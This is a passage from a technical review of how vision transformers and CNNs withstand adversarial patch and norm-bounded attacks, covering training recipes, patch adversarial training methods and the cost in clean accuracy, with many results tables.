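With that reservation, the results resemble those of Fu and colleagues, who found that packing a fixed number of changed pixels into one token hurt a normally trained ViT relative to a CNN. After ℓ∞ training, DeiT-small leads the first ResNet-50 by 18.8 points when the changed pixels may be anywhere, but by only 6.9 points when they form a square. Adversarial training has not removed the ViT's relative weakness to concentrated changes.

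The shape of the attacked region also matters. A two-pixel frame covers 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, and the attacker can set them freely, as in a patch. Yet ConvNeXt-T has the highest accuracy of the seven networks under the patch and the lowest under the frame. Its rank changes this much between two similar attacks, so results from attacks that spread their changes call for even more caution.

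### Why an ℓ1 attack is closer to a patch than an ℓ∞ attack is

For small changes, an attack δ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value i. An ℓ∞ attacker gets the most out of this by moving every value in the image by the full ε. An ℓ1 attacker has a budget B for the sum of all the changes, so

$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i \;\le\; B\,\max_i |g_i|$$

and the best strategy is to spend the budget where the gradient is largest. Because a value can't leave the range from 0 to 1, the attacker pushes the most sensitive value as far as it will go, then the next, until the budget runs out. The result is a few large changes and an otherwise untouched image. A patch has the same character, while an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can't make a single large change.

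The budgets still differ a lot, and each attacker can make changes that the other can't. If each change is 0.5, an ℓ1 budget of 75 allows changes to 150 values, which is 50 full-colour pixels, or about a fifth of one token. Changing every value in a token by 0.5 would take a budget of 384, about five times as much, and a patch attacker may make even larger changes. But the ℓ1 attacker can change values anywhere in the image, and can change one colour of a pixel without changing the other two.

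Both differences tend to help a ViT. In Fu and colleagues' sparse attacks on normally trained models, DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50 when only a few pixels could change or when the pixels could lie anywhere, but less robust when most of a token could change. An ℓ1 attack spreads a small budget over the image, so a ViT could easily be more robust than a CNN to ℓ1 attacks and still be less robust to larger patches.

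In Croce and Hein's results, ℓ1 accuracy looks like a poor stand-in for patch accuracy. Their modified ResNet-50 has an ℓ1 accuracy of 11.2%, against 3.9% for the retrained one, but gained only 0.8 points under the patch. DeiT-small leads ConvNeXt-T by 12.5 points under ℓ1, but the two are tied under the patch.

Across the seven networks, the rank correlation with patch accuracy is 0.75 for both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and about 0.4 for ℓ∞ attacks. With so few networks, even 0.75 is not significant at the usual 5% level, and much of that correlation comes from the ordinary ResNets, which are near the bottom on both measures. The ℓ1 results may help spot a network that is weak against all attacks it wasn't trained on, but they are too rough to rank two good networks.

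### Larger models and the convolutional stem

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) give the most thorough comparison of modern architectures after ℓ∞ training in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained ViTs and ConvNeXts at ε = 4/255 with two attack steps per image, then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images with the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits as in Croce and Hein's tests. They did not run any patch attacks.

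Their main architectural change was to the stem, the first part of the network. A standard ViT cuts the image into separate 16×16 squares in a single step. The new stem replaces that step with four convolutional layers, each of which halves the height and width of the grid, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. The ViT still gets 14×14 = 196 tokens, but they now draw on overlapping parts of the image. ConvNeXt normally starts by cutting the image into 4×4 squares, and two convolutional layers replace that step.

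The results below show robust accuracy in percent for small models trained for 300 epochs. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S forms 16×16 tokens like a ViT, but mixes them with convolutions instead of self-attention.

| Small network | Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Separate squares | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Separate squares | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S | Separate squares | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
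| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

With the standard stem, the three networks perform almost equally under ℓ1. The convolutional stem adds about 10 to 13 points to each, far more than the two or three points that then separate them. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no self-attention, does at least as well as the ViT under ℓ1, so at this size the ViT's robustness to unseen attacks can't be due to self-attention alone.

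The families differ in the larger models. All the networks in the next table have the convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues trained the medium models for 50 epochs and the large ones for 250.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S (medium) | 52.4 | 50.9 | 25.6 |
| ViT-M (medium) | 48.8 | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B (large) | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B (large) | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

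ConvNeXt leads at every size on the attack used in training, though by only about 1.5 points in the small and large pairs. The ViT leads at every size under ℓ1, with a margin of 8.7 points in the large pair. Under ℓ2, the ViT leads in the small and large pairs and ties with ConvNeXt in the medium pair. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is a clear winner.

The stem doesn't explain ViT-B's advantage over ConvNeXt-B, the other large model. After 50 epochs, ViT-B reached 33.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks with the standard stem and 31.2% with the convolutional one, while ConvNeXt-B reached about 24% with either. Self-attention may therefore matter more in large networks, but there was no large Isotropic ConvNeXt to test this.

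An 8.7-point lead under ℓ1 is smaller than the lead DeiT-small had over ConvNeXt-T when the two performed equally under patch attacks, so these results do not show that ViT-B would withstand a patch better than ConvNeXt-B. The convolutional stem might separately help against patches. Because its filters overlap, no patch can fill exactly one token without affecting its neighbours, which should make it harder to control a single key completely. But the overlap could also spread the patch's influence to more tokens at the stem. Patch attacks on these models would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

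It is also unclear why the stem helps so much under ℓ1 and ℓ2, and Singh and colleagues leave the question open. Croce and Hein had earlier replaced the first layer of a ResNet-50 with one that cuts the image into separate squares. That raised ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% and left ℓ∞ accuracy almost unchanged. They suggested that working on separate groups of pixels reduces the dimension of the input, so protection against one norm carries over better to another. But the later convolutional stem uses overlapping groups and does better still, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

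### How far training choices move the order

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 and got very different rankings depending on a few settings. One was the activation function, which a network applies to each value between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

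| Network and training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% |
| DeiT-small with the ResNet recipe | 31.9% |
| DeiT-small with its own recipe | 40.3% |

The ViT leads the CNN by eight points when the first row is compared with the last, but trails it by eight when the middle two rows are compared. With the better setting for each, the two models tie, and they also tie under AutoAttack, at 35.5%.

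DeiT-small's training collapsed when strong data augmentation was used from the start, leaving the model with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues raised this to about 44% by increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that transformers normally use, and became unstable with strong augmentation.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* found other settings that success depends on. On CIFAR-10, DeiT-small reached 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack when the size of each gradient update was capped, and 10%, the level of guessing, without the cap. Starting from normally pretrained weights also helped a lot. The resulting recipe uses SGD, a simpler optimiser than AdamW. The ResNet recipe that had lowered DeiT-small's accuracy by eight points also used SGD, but the two findings are compatible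 because that recipe also dropped the strong augmentation, while the newer one keeps MixUp and CutMix and adds pretraining and the cap.

With this recipe, the ranking depended on the dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 for the two small datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, 49.0% | Swin-tiny, 44.0% |
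| Imagenette | ResNet-50, 61.0% | Swin-tiny, 71.8% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2, 38.1% | Swin-B, 38.6% |

The paper attributes the CIFAR-10 result to the images' low resolution, which suits transformers poorly. The Imagenette gap may be partly due to differences in training, since the transformers were pretrained on the full ImageNet and the CNNs used a different default setup.

Whether transformers are more robust than CNNs also depends on ε. In the fast adversarial training experiments of Wu and colleagues, the transformers led consistently at 2/255, but at 4/255 ResNet-101 had 33.3% accuracy under PGD and beat five of the nine transformers in the main results. Later training methods can also change which architecture is more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 regularisation technique that made ViTs more robust than CNNs.

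These are all ℓ∞ results, but the training recipe also affects robustness to unseen attacks. Singh and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-S that different groups had trained, all with the standard stem.

| ViT-S trained by | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 21.8% |
| Another group | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | 44.0% | 15.1% |

The version with the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy has the highest ℓ1 accuracy, about twice that of the second. Similarly, adding heavy augmentation to ConvNeXt-T's training raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its ℓ1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. Tuning a recipe for the training attack can therefore make a network less robust to other attacks.

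The largest lead in the Patch-Fool appendix was 5.3 points, smaller than the swings Bai and colleagues produced by changing routine settings. Patch accuracy might vary less, since Croce and Hein's two ResNet-50s, which were trained differently, were only 1.8 points apart under the patch, about one standard error. But with only one training recipe per network, the appendix can't separate the effect of DeiT-tiny's architecture from how well the recipe suited it.

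That experiment used only one attack step per image in training, which now seems less of a concern. Singh and colleagues found that a second step raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T only from 46.4% to 47.5%, so using one step lowers accuracy only slightly if training doesn't collapse.

### Ready-made patches

Testing many networks on the same patches takes less computation than optimising new patches for each network. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten such patches for *ImageNet-Patch*, each 50×50 pixels and covering about 5% of the image. They optimised every patch on three normally trained CNNs at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) to push any image towards a chosen class, such as "banana" or "soap dispenser", then pasted the patches onto 5,000 images with random rotations and shifts.

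The three adversarially trained networks in the detailed results are all ResNet-50s. Wong and colleagues trained one of them with fast adversarial training.

| Network | No patch | With patch | Assigned to the patch's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, used to make the patches | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet, normal training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet, normal training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
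| Inception v3, normal training | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (first) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (second) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (Wong and colleagues) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

The adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 16 points, compared with 20 to 28 for the three normally trained networks that were not used to make the patches. They almost never chose the class the patch was designed to produce. Some of their remaining errors probably have nothing to do with the optimised pattern, because a square this large can hide part of the object.

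Pintor and colleagues also tested the patches on 127 networks. The adversarially trained group kept more of its accuracy than the overall trend predicted, but its advantage was smaller than under the attacks used in its training. The paper reports no separate figures for vision transformers, so the benchmark can't be used to compare ViTs with CNNs.

Tests with ready-made patches also greatly understate what a white-box attacker can do. Croce and Hein's patch had about a tenth of the area of the ready-made patches, yet it left adversarially trained ResNet-50s with 14.5% to 16.3% accuracy, compared with 38.5% to 49.5% for such networks under the ready-made patches. A ready-made patch has to work on every image, in a random position, and on a network that wasn't used to make it. It also has to make the network predict one particular class, which is harder than causing any error. Pintor and colleagues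 describe their benchmark as a quick first check and say that attacking the target network directly is more accurate.

These patches would also be a biased test of a ViT against a CNN, because all three source networks were CNNs. In the detailed results, SqueezeNet, one of the source networks, predicted the patch's target class on 61.0% of images, while no network outside the sources did so on more than 10.6%. *The Unseen Adversaries* also used these patches, so the resilience it found in transformers may be partly due to the patches having been optimised on CNNs. A fairer set would include patches optimised on transformers.

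Singh and colleagues have published their trained models, which they tested on the same 5,000 images that Pintor and colleagues used. Running the ready-made patches on those models would be easy, but a white-box patch attack with one and several patches per image would be far more useful, because it would show whether the CNN's multi-token lead in the Patch-Fool appendix holds for larger and better-trained networks. No such test seems to have appeared, even in the 2025 and 2026 work on patch attacks.

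## Experiments that train on patches

The adversarially trained networks in the comparisons above were all trained on faint, image-wide changes. Training on patches instead makes the training attack more like the test attack and gives much more protection. The main studies of patch training used only CNNs, so they show how well it works and what it depends on, but not whether ViTs or CNNs gain more from it.

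### Why ℓ∞ training and smoothing failed against physical attacks

Much of the case for patch training comes from Wu and colleagues, whose eyeglass attack on face recognition left ℓ∞-trained CNNs below 40% accuracy. They also attacked a small traffic-sign CNN with stickers on stop signs. They tested a second defence, randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (1,000 here) and returns the class the network predicts most often.

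Against the eyeglasses, smoothing kept less than 20% accuracy even when the attack was fairly weak. It did better on the stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network still recognised 25% of them, the best ℓ∞-trained network 42.5% and the best smoothed network 62.5%. (There were only 40 signs, so each one is worth 2.5 points.)

Both defences worked against the attacks they were designed for. With the strongest noise, the smoothed face network kept 83.0% accuracy under an attack with an ℓ2 norm of 3. The eyeglass frames cover about 9,800 of the image's values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a much larger ℓ2 norm of about 49.

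On faces, ℓ∞ training sometimes made networks more vulnerable to patches. Wu and colleagues also attacked with a single reusable patch, like the toaster sticker. When it covered 5% of the image, the undefended network kept 80.7% accuracy, while the eight ℓ∞-trained networks kept at most 57.4%. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because one of the eight had 97.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.5% under the patch. Tramèr and Boneh's two-class example had suggested that training against small changes could make a network more vulnerable to large ones, and this looks like a case of that happening in practice.

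ℓ∞ training did improve patch robustness in other tests. With 15% of the face covered, the best ℓ∞-trained network scored 36.0%, compared with 19.4% for the undefended one. On traffic signs, ℓ∞ training usually helped at 5% coverage too. The Patch-Fool appendix also reports that ℓ∞ training made both DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 more robust to patches.

### The training loop

Patch adversarial training keeps the min-max form of ℓ∞ training, but the attacker now chooses a location as well as pixel values. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the objective as

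$$\min_w \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),y)\big]\Big\}$$

where f is the network, w its weights, m the mask that marks the patch's location, and δ the patch's contents. The second term is the ordinary loss on clean images, which make up half of each batch. For each image in the other half, the trainer chooses a location, fills it with random pixel values, runs PGD on those values without the small ε, and updates the weights on the patched image. Some versions also move the patch between PGD steps.

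The patch's location is harder to optimise than its pixels because the patch sits at whole-pixel positions, so there is no gradient from one position to the next.

### Ways of choosing the location

The most thorough method would optimise a patch at every position and keep the most damaging one. Wu and colleagues used 224×224 face images and moved their rectangles in steps of five pixels. A 100×50 rectangle then has 875 possible positions, so 50 PGD steps at each would take 43,750 gradient computations for a single training image.

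They therefore choose the patch's position first and then optimize its pixels. In the version they call exhaustive search, they slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, keep the position where the loss is highest, and run PGD only there. A gradient-guided version needs less computation. It first computes the gradient of the loss for the unpatched image and sums the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest totals.

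Rao and colleagues start the patch at a random position and move it as they update its pixels. After each pixel update, they try shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. A faster variant tries one random direction per step.

*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to predict where a patch would do damage. For each image, this network outputs a mixture of five Gaussians over position and rotation, from which the trainer draws locations. The network's training objective also rewards a wide spread, which keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single point.

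The search takes more computation for object detectors, which locate and label every object in a scene, because each object can carry its own patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places a patch at random within each object's bounding box, divides the patch into smaller squares, and attacks only the half of the squares with the largest average gradients.

| Search method | Extra work for each attacked image |
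|---|---|
| Grey rectangle at every position (Wu and colleagues) | 875 forward passes for a 100×50 rectangle |
| Grey rectangle at the best 30 positions (Wu and colleagues) | One gradient computation and 30 forward passes |
| Local moves in four directions (Rao and colleagues) | Four forward passes per pixel step |
| Local moves in one random direction (Rao and colleagues) | One forward pass per pixel step |
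| Learned distribution (Wei and colleagues) | Training a second network |
| Squares with large gradients (Li and colleagues) | Almost none |

A forward pass runs the network once without computing gradients.

Exhaustive search takes more computation than gradient-guided search, and it is unclear whether its results justify the difference. For the stop-sign tests, each search was used to train eight versions of the network, which differed in rectangle shape and number of PGD steps. The best version kept 90.5% accuracy with exhaustive search and 84% with gradient-guided search, but the averages over all eight were almost equal, at 81.9% and 81.1%. On faces, exhaustive search gave slightly better protection against the eyeglasses.

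### How much protection patch training gives

Wu and colleagues trained networks on images with a rectangle covering about 10% of each face or 5% of each traffic sign. All sixteen versions of the traffic-sign network kept 71% to 90.5% accuracy under the 1,000-step sticker attack, compared with 62.5% for the best smoothed network. The face networks also clearly outperformed both older defences against the eyeglasses attack. Neither attack uses a single rectangle, so the protection carried over to shapes not used in training.

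Rao and colleagues tested more demanding attacks, in which the patch could also move. They trained ResNet-20, a small CNN, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each 8×8 patch covered 6.25% of a 32×32 image and had to stay outside the central 10×10 pixels so that it could not hide the object. They attacked each image 33 times from different starting points and counted it as an error if any attempt succeeded.

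The table gives robust error in percent (100 minus robust accuracy), so lower is better. "Moving" means the attacker used the four-direction search.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, fixed corner | CIFAR-10, random position | CIFAR-10, moving | GTSRB, fixed corner | GTSRB, random position | GTSRB, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Random noise, random position | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
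| Optimised, fixed corner | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Optimised, random position | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimised, moving in one random direction | 40.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Optimised, moving in the best of four directions | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

Patch training cut the error on traffic signs from 98.8% to about 10%, but the best CIFAR-10 network still failed on 45.1% of images. Training on patches of random noise gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so a network has to be trained on optimised patches, not just on partly covered images.

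These errors depend heavily on the strength of the test attack. When the attacker placed patches at random, the CIFAR-10 network trained on random positions had an error of 18.1% after 100 attack steps and 57.2% after 1,000. A short attack would have made this defence look much better than it is. The stop-sign results seem more reliable, since accuracy barely changed between 10 and 1,000 steps (92% and 90.5% for the best network).

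Rao and colleagues also compared the methods with a limit of 50 forward passes per training image. On CIFAR-10, random placement with 50 pixel steps had an error of 35.7% against moving patches. The limit allowed the four-direction search only ten pixel steps, and its error was 56.5%. The one-direction search, with 25 steps, had an error of 62.8%. On GTSRB, the one-direction search did best, with an error of 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random placement and 23.2% for the four-direction search.

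This budget leaves out gradient computation, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass. By that estimate, random placement used about twice as much computing time as the four-direction search and about 1.5 times as much as the one-direction search. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that extra pixel steps are valuable, but it does not fairly test whether searching for a location is worthwhile.

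### Training against one patch for all images

An attacker with a printed sticker can't compute new pixels for every photograph. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, therefore trained against universal patches, which have to work on any image. The inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\big[L(\theta, F(x,\xi,r), y)\big]$$

where F pastes the patch ξ onto image x at a random position r. The maximum is now over a single patch for the whole dataset, and solving this again after every weight update would be far too slow.

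Meta adversarial training avoids this by keeping a stock of patches and improving them alongside the network. The image-classification version stores 1,000. For each training image, it draws five of them with random positions, picks the one that produces the highest loss, and improves it with five gradient steps. It trains the network on the improved patch ξ and then moves the stored patch Ξ part of the way towards it:

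$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi,\qquad \sigma = 0.25$$

Each stored patch has its own target class, which keeps the stock varied.

Metzen and colleagues tested their training method with a ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images, using patches that covered 14% of the image. Under the strongest of four attacks, their method gave an average accuracy of 53% over five training runs, compared with 2% after ordinary training and 6% after training on patches made separately for each image. Training this way took about two days on one graphics card, an hour longer than training on image-specific patches. Ordinary training took 11 hours.

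Unlike Metzen and colleagues, Rao and colleagues found that training on image-specific patches also protects against universal ones. For one target class, a universal patch gave a robust error of 74.8% on the normally trained network and 9.1% on the best patch-trained one. Rao and colleagues' patches covered less than half as much of the image and lay outside the centre, and they used 25 attack steps in training instead of five. Metzen and colleagues also searched much harder for a damaging patch, with 2,500 steps and many combinations of settings. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

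### Patches that differ from the training patches

The worst failures came from changing the patch's location. The GTSRB network trained on patches in one corner had an error of 3.0% when the test patch was in the same corner and 93.9% when it could move. Rao and colleagues suggest that a patch's location may matter more than its content, at least on that dataset.

Size also affects accuracy. The next table gives the face networks' accuracy, in percent, under a universal patch. Both training rectangles cover about 10% of the image, and Wu and colleagues placed them by exhaustive search.

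| Share of the image covered by the test patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Trained on 100×50 rectangles | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Trained on 70×70 squares | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

The protection lasts for patches up to one and a half times the training size, then drops quickly. Part of the drop may occur because a larger patch hides more of the face. Results beyond the training size vary a lot between versions. With 20% covered, a network trained on 70×70 squares kept 63.2% accuracy when exhaustive search placed the squares during training and 92.2% when the gradient-guided search did. On traffic signs, accuracy declined more gradually, from 90.7% with 5% covered to 58.7% with 25% covered.

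Training on larger patches doesn't necessarily solve this. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch size in training, their detector became much less robust to several attacks. They guess that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such patches, or that the patches destroyed too much information about the object. They instead combined small patches with an ℓ∞ perturbation of the whole image, limited to 4/255. This helped against adversarial clothing, which covers most of a person's body with a pattern. Training on patches alone had worked poorly against it. With the combined training, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, reached 60.2% average precision against one clothing attack, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another.

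A patch's starting pattern can matter as much as its size. One of the universal-patch defences that Metzen and colleagues tested kept 41% accuracy when the attack started from random noise, but 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph. Their own method's worst-case accuracy was 23% when its stored patches had started as noise and 53% when they had started as photographs. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a way of generating training patches, describes the most common form of patch training as pasting adversarial patches at random onto the training images. Metzen and colleagues warn that a network can easily overfit to such patches if they are never updated.

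The learned-distribution method of Wei and colleagues gives narrower protection than the other methods. Their attacker has a fixed picture, such as a cartoon sticker, and can choose only its position and rotation. Training on these stickers reduced the success rate of their strongest attack on FaceNet, a face-recognition CNN, from 84.3% to 1.6%. On a second CNN, ArcFace, it reduced the success rate of a related attack from 53.2% to 1.4%, but training with randomly placed patches was nearly as effective, reducing it to 2.2%. The training doesn't include patches with pixels optimised against the network, so the results don't show how the network would perform under a white-box attack that can change the pixels.

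### Why results on CNNs cannot settle the ranking

None of these four studies trained a ViT. Wu and colleagues trained VGG-Face and a small traffic-sign CNN, Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, and Metzen and colleagues trained a ResNet and YOLOv3, a convolutional object detector. Wei and colleagues trained FaceNet and ArcFace, and also used their stickers to attack normally trained ViTs. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 68.8% to 27.5% for ResNet-50. This fits the earlier pattern of ViTs doing well under weaker attacks, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from patch training.

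Li and colleagues (2025) cite only three earlier works that train classifiers on patches, all of them on CNNs, though a study that trains both a ViT and a CNN on patches under one protocol may exist. Recent work on ViTs often uses other defences. For example, *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds a filter into a ViT to suppress damaged regions and reports 46.3% robust accuracy against four patches that each cover 1% of the image.

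*The Unseen Adversaries* gives a small hint that CNNs and ViTs might learn differently from patches. It trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones, using image features from either VGG16, a CNN, or a ViT. The VGG16 features worked better for patches that had appeared in training, and the ViT features worked better for new ones. But only the simple classifiers learned from the patches, and detecting a patch is a different task from classifying the object despite it.

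A ViT might gain more from patch training than a CNN, because patch training could produce many images on which one token captures attention, while ℓ∞ training probably produces few. However, the training attack would have to find those patches, and plain PGD follows gradients that mostly do not account for the attention weights. A ViT trained with plain PGD could therefore resist PGD patches and still fail under Attention-Fool.

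The token grid adds a problem that CNNs don't have. A 16×16 patch fits in 43,681 positions on a 224×224 image, but it fills exactly one token in only 196 of them, or 0.4%. Training with randomly placed patches of this size would almost never include the aligned patches that work best against normally trained ViTs. A patch at least 31 pixels wide covers at least one whole token wherever it lands. The size and position of training patches could therefore affect a ViT in ways that experiments on CNNs would not reveal.

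Comparing a patch-trained CNN from one paper with a patch-trained ViT from another wouldn't help much either. On CIFAR-10, changing only the patch location and the number of attack steps in training reduced ResNet-20's error against moving patches from 85.1% to 35.7%. After ℓ∞ training, DeiT-small outperformed ResNet-50 by at most about seven points under a patch attack, which is too small a difference to attribute to architecture unless both networks had the same training.

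## The cost in clean accuracy

ℓ∞ adversarial training makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. In the Patch-Fool appendix it cost ResNet-18 11.65 points of clean accuracy and DeiT-tiny only 5.67, so the ViT seems to pay about half as much for its robustness. Larger ViTs don't consistently share this advantage, and the training recipe affects clean accuracy at least as much as the architecture does. Patch training has cost almost nothing, but the evidence for that comes from small images and fairly easy tasks.

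### Clean accuracy before and after training

The table gives clean accuracy in percent. The ℓ∞ training used ε = 4/255 except in the first row.

| Network | Source | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, ε = 2/255 | Fu and colleagues | 72.0 | 67.4 | 4.6 |
| DeiT-tiny | Fu and colleagues | 72.0 | 66.4 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Fu and colleagues | 71.8 | 60.1 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-small | Bai and colleagues | 76.8 | 66.6 | 10.2 |
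| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 76.9 | 67.4 | 9.5 |
| ViT-S, standard stem | Singh and colleagues | about 80 | 69.2 | about 11 |
| ConvNeXt-T, standard stem | Singh and colleagues | 81.4 | 72.4 | 9.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | about 79 | 72.6 | about 7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 80.9 | 72.7 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, short training | Croce and Hein | 70.9 | 60.7 | 10.2 |
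| ConvNeXt-T, short training | Croce and Hein | 71.8 | 65.2 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-20, patch training, CIFAR-10 | Rao and colleagues | 90.3 | 91.2 | −0.9 |
| ResNet-20, patch training, GTSRB | Rao and colleagues | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |

These accuracy losses don't all measure the same thing. Fu and colleagues' "before" figures come from official weights and their "after" figures from a training recipe they barely describe, so the loss includes any effect of changing the recipe. Croce and Hein trained the normal versions themselves, also on a short schedule, so their losses are easier to interpret. Singh and colleagues produced the "after" figures for Bai and colleagues' two networks by testing them on a different set of images.

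### What the loss buys

The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy each network in the Patch-Fool appendix gained, in total and per point of clean accuracy lost. For ResNet-18 with three tokens attacked, the starting robust accuracy is 0.40%, the more plausible of the two published figures.

| Tokens attacked | DeiT-tiny, gain | Per point lost | ResNet-18, gain | Per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
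| 1 | 18.47 | 3.3 | 10.82 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 1.1 | 8.98 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.5 | 5.69 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 2.57 | 0.2 |

Against one-token attacks, DeiT-tiny gains much more robustness than ResNet-18 for the clean accuracy it loses, but the difference mostly disappears with two or more tokens. DeiT-tiny's one-token advantage is partly due to having more room to improve. After normal training, it kept only 4% accuracy under this attack, while ResNet-18 kept nearly 13%.

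The ratio is useful for deciding whether to train a given network adversarially at all. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, and the network has clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, its average accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

If adversarial training gains a network r points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, it reduces total errors when q, the share of images attacked, is above 1/(1 + r). For one-token attacks, this threshold is 23% for DeiT-tiny and 52% for ResNet-18. Few classifiers face that many attacks. But an error caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one, and if it does ten times as much, DeiT-tiny's threshold falls to 3%.

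Doubling ε from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered DeiT-tiny's clean accuracy by another 1.08 points. With about 2,500 test images, a drop that small could be due to chance. Its accuracy against one-token attacks rose by 2.73 points, which is about 2.4 standard errors, so that gain is probably real.

### Which network is the better choice?

Which network to deploy depends on clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training, and the comparison should also include the normally trained versions. The robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost isn't enough to decide, because it favors networks that had low robust accuracy to begin with.

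Under one-token attacks, the normally trained ResNet-18 has the highest average accuracy when the attacker alters between about 3% and 36% of images. From there up to 86%, the adversarially trained DeiT-tiny is best, and above that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 is. (Below 3%, the normally trained DeiT-tiny leads by less than a quarter of a point.)

Under two-token attacks, the adversarially trained DeiT-tiny is never the best of the four models. The normally trained ResNet-18 is best when about 9% to 57% of inputs are attacked, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 is best above that. Counting errors on attacked inputs more heavily lowers these thresholds, but the adversarially trained DeiT-tiny is still never best, because this only changes the weights on the same clean and attacked accuracies.

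The fooling rate is more useful than robust accuracy for comparing the architectures themselves. The table gives the complement of the fooling rate, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

| Tokens attacked | DeiT-tiny, share surviving | ResNet-18, share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 39.0% |
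| 2 | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

ResNet-18's one-token lead is 1.0 point in robust accuracy, which is effectively a tie, but 5.2 points on this measure. The larger lead is about three standard errors, so it is a fairly clear win for the CNN.

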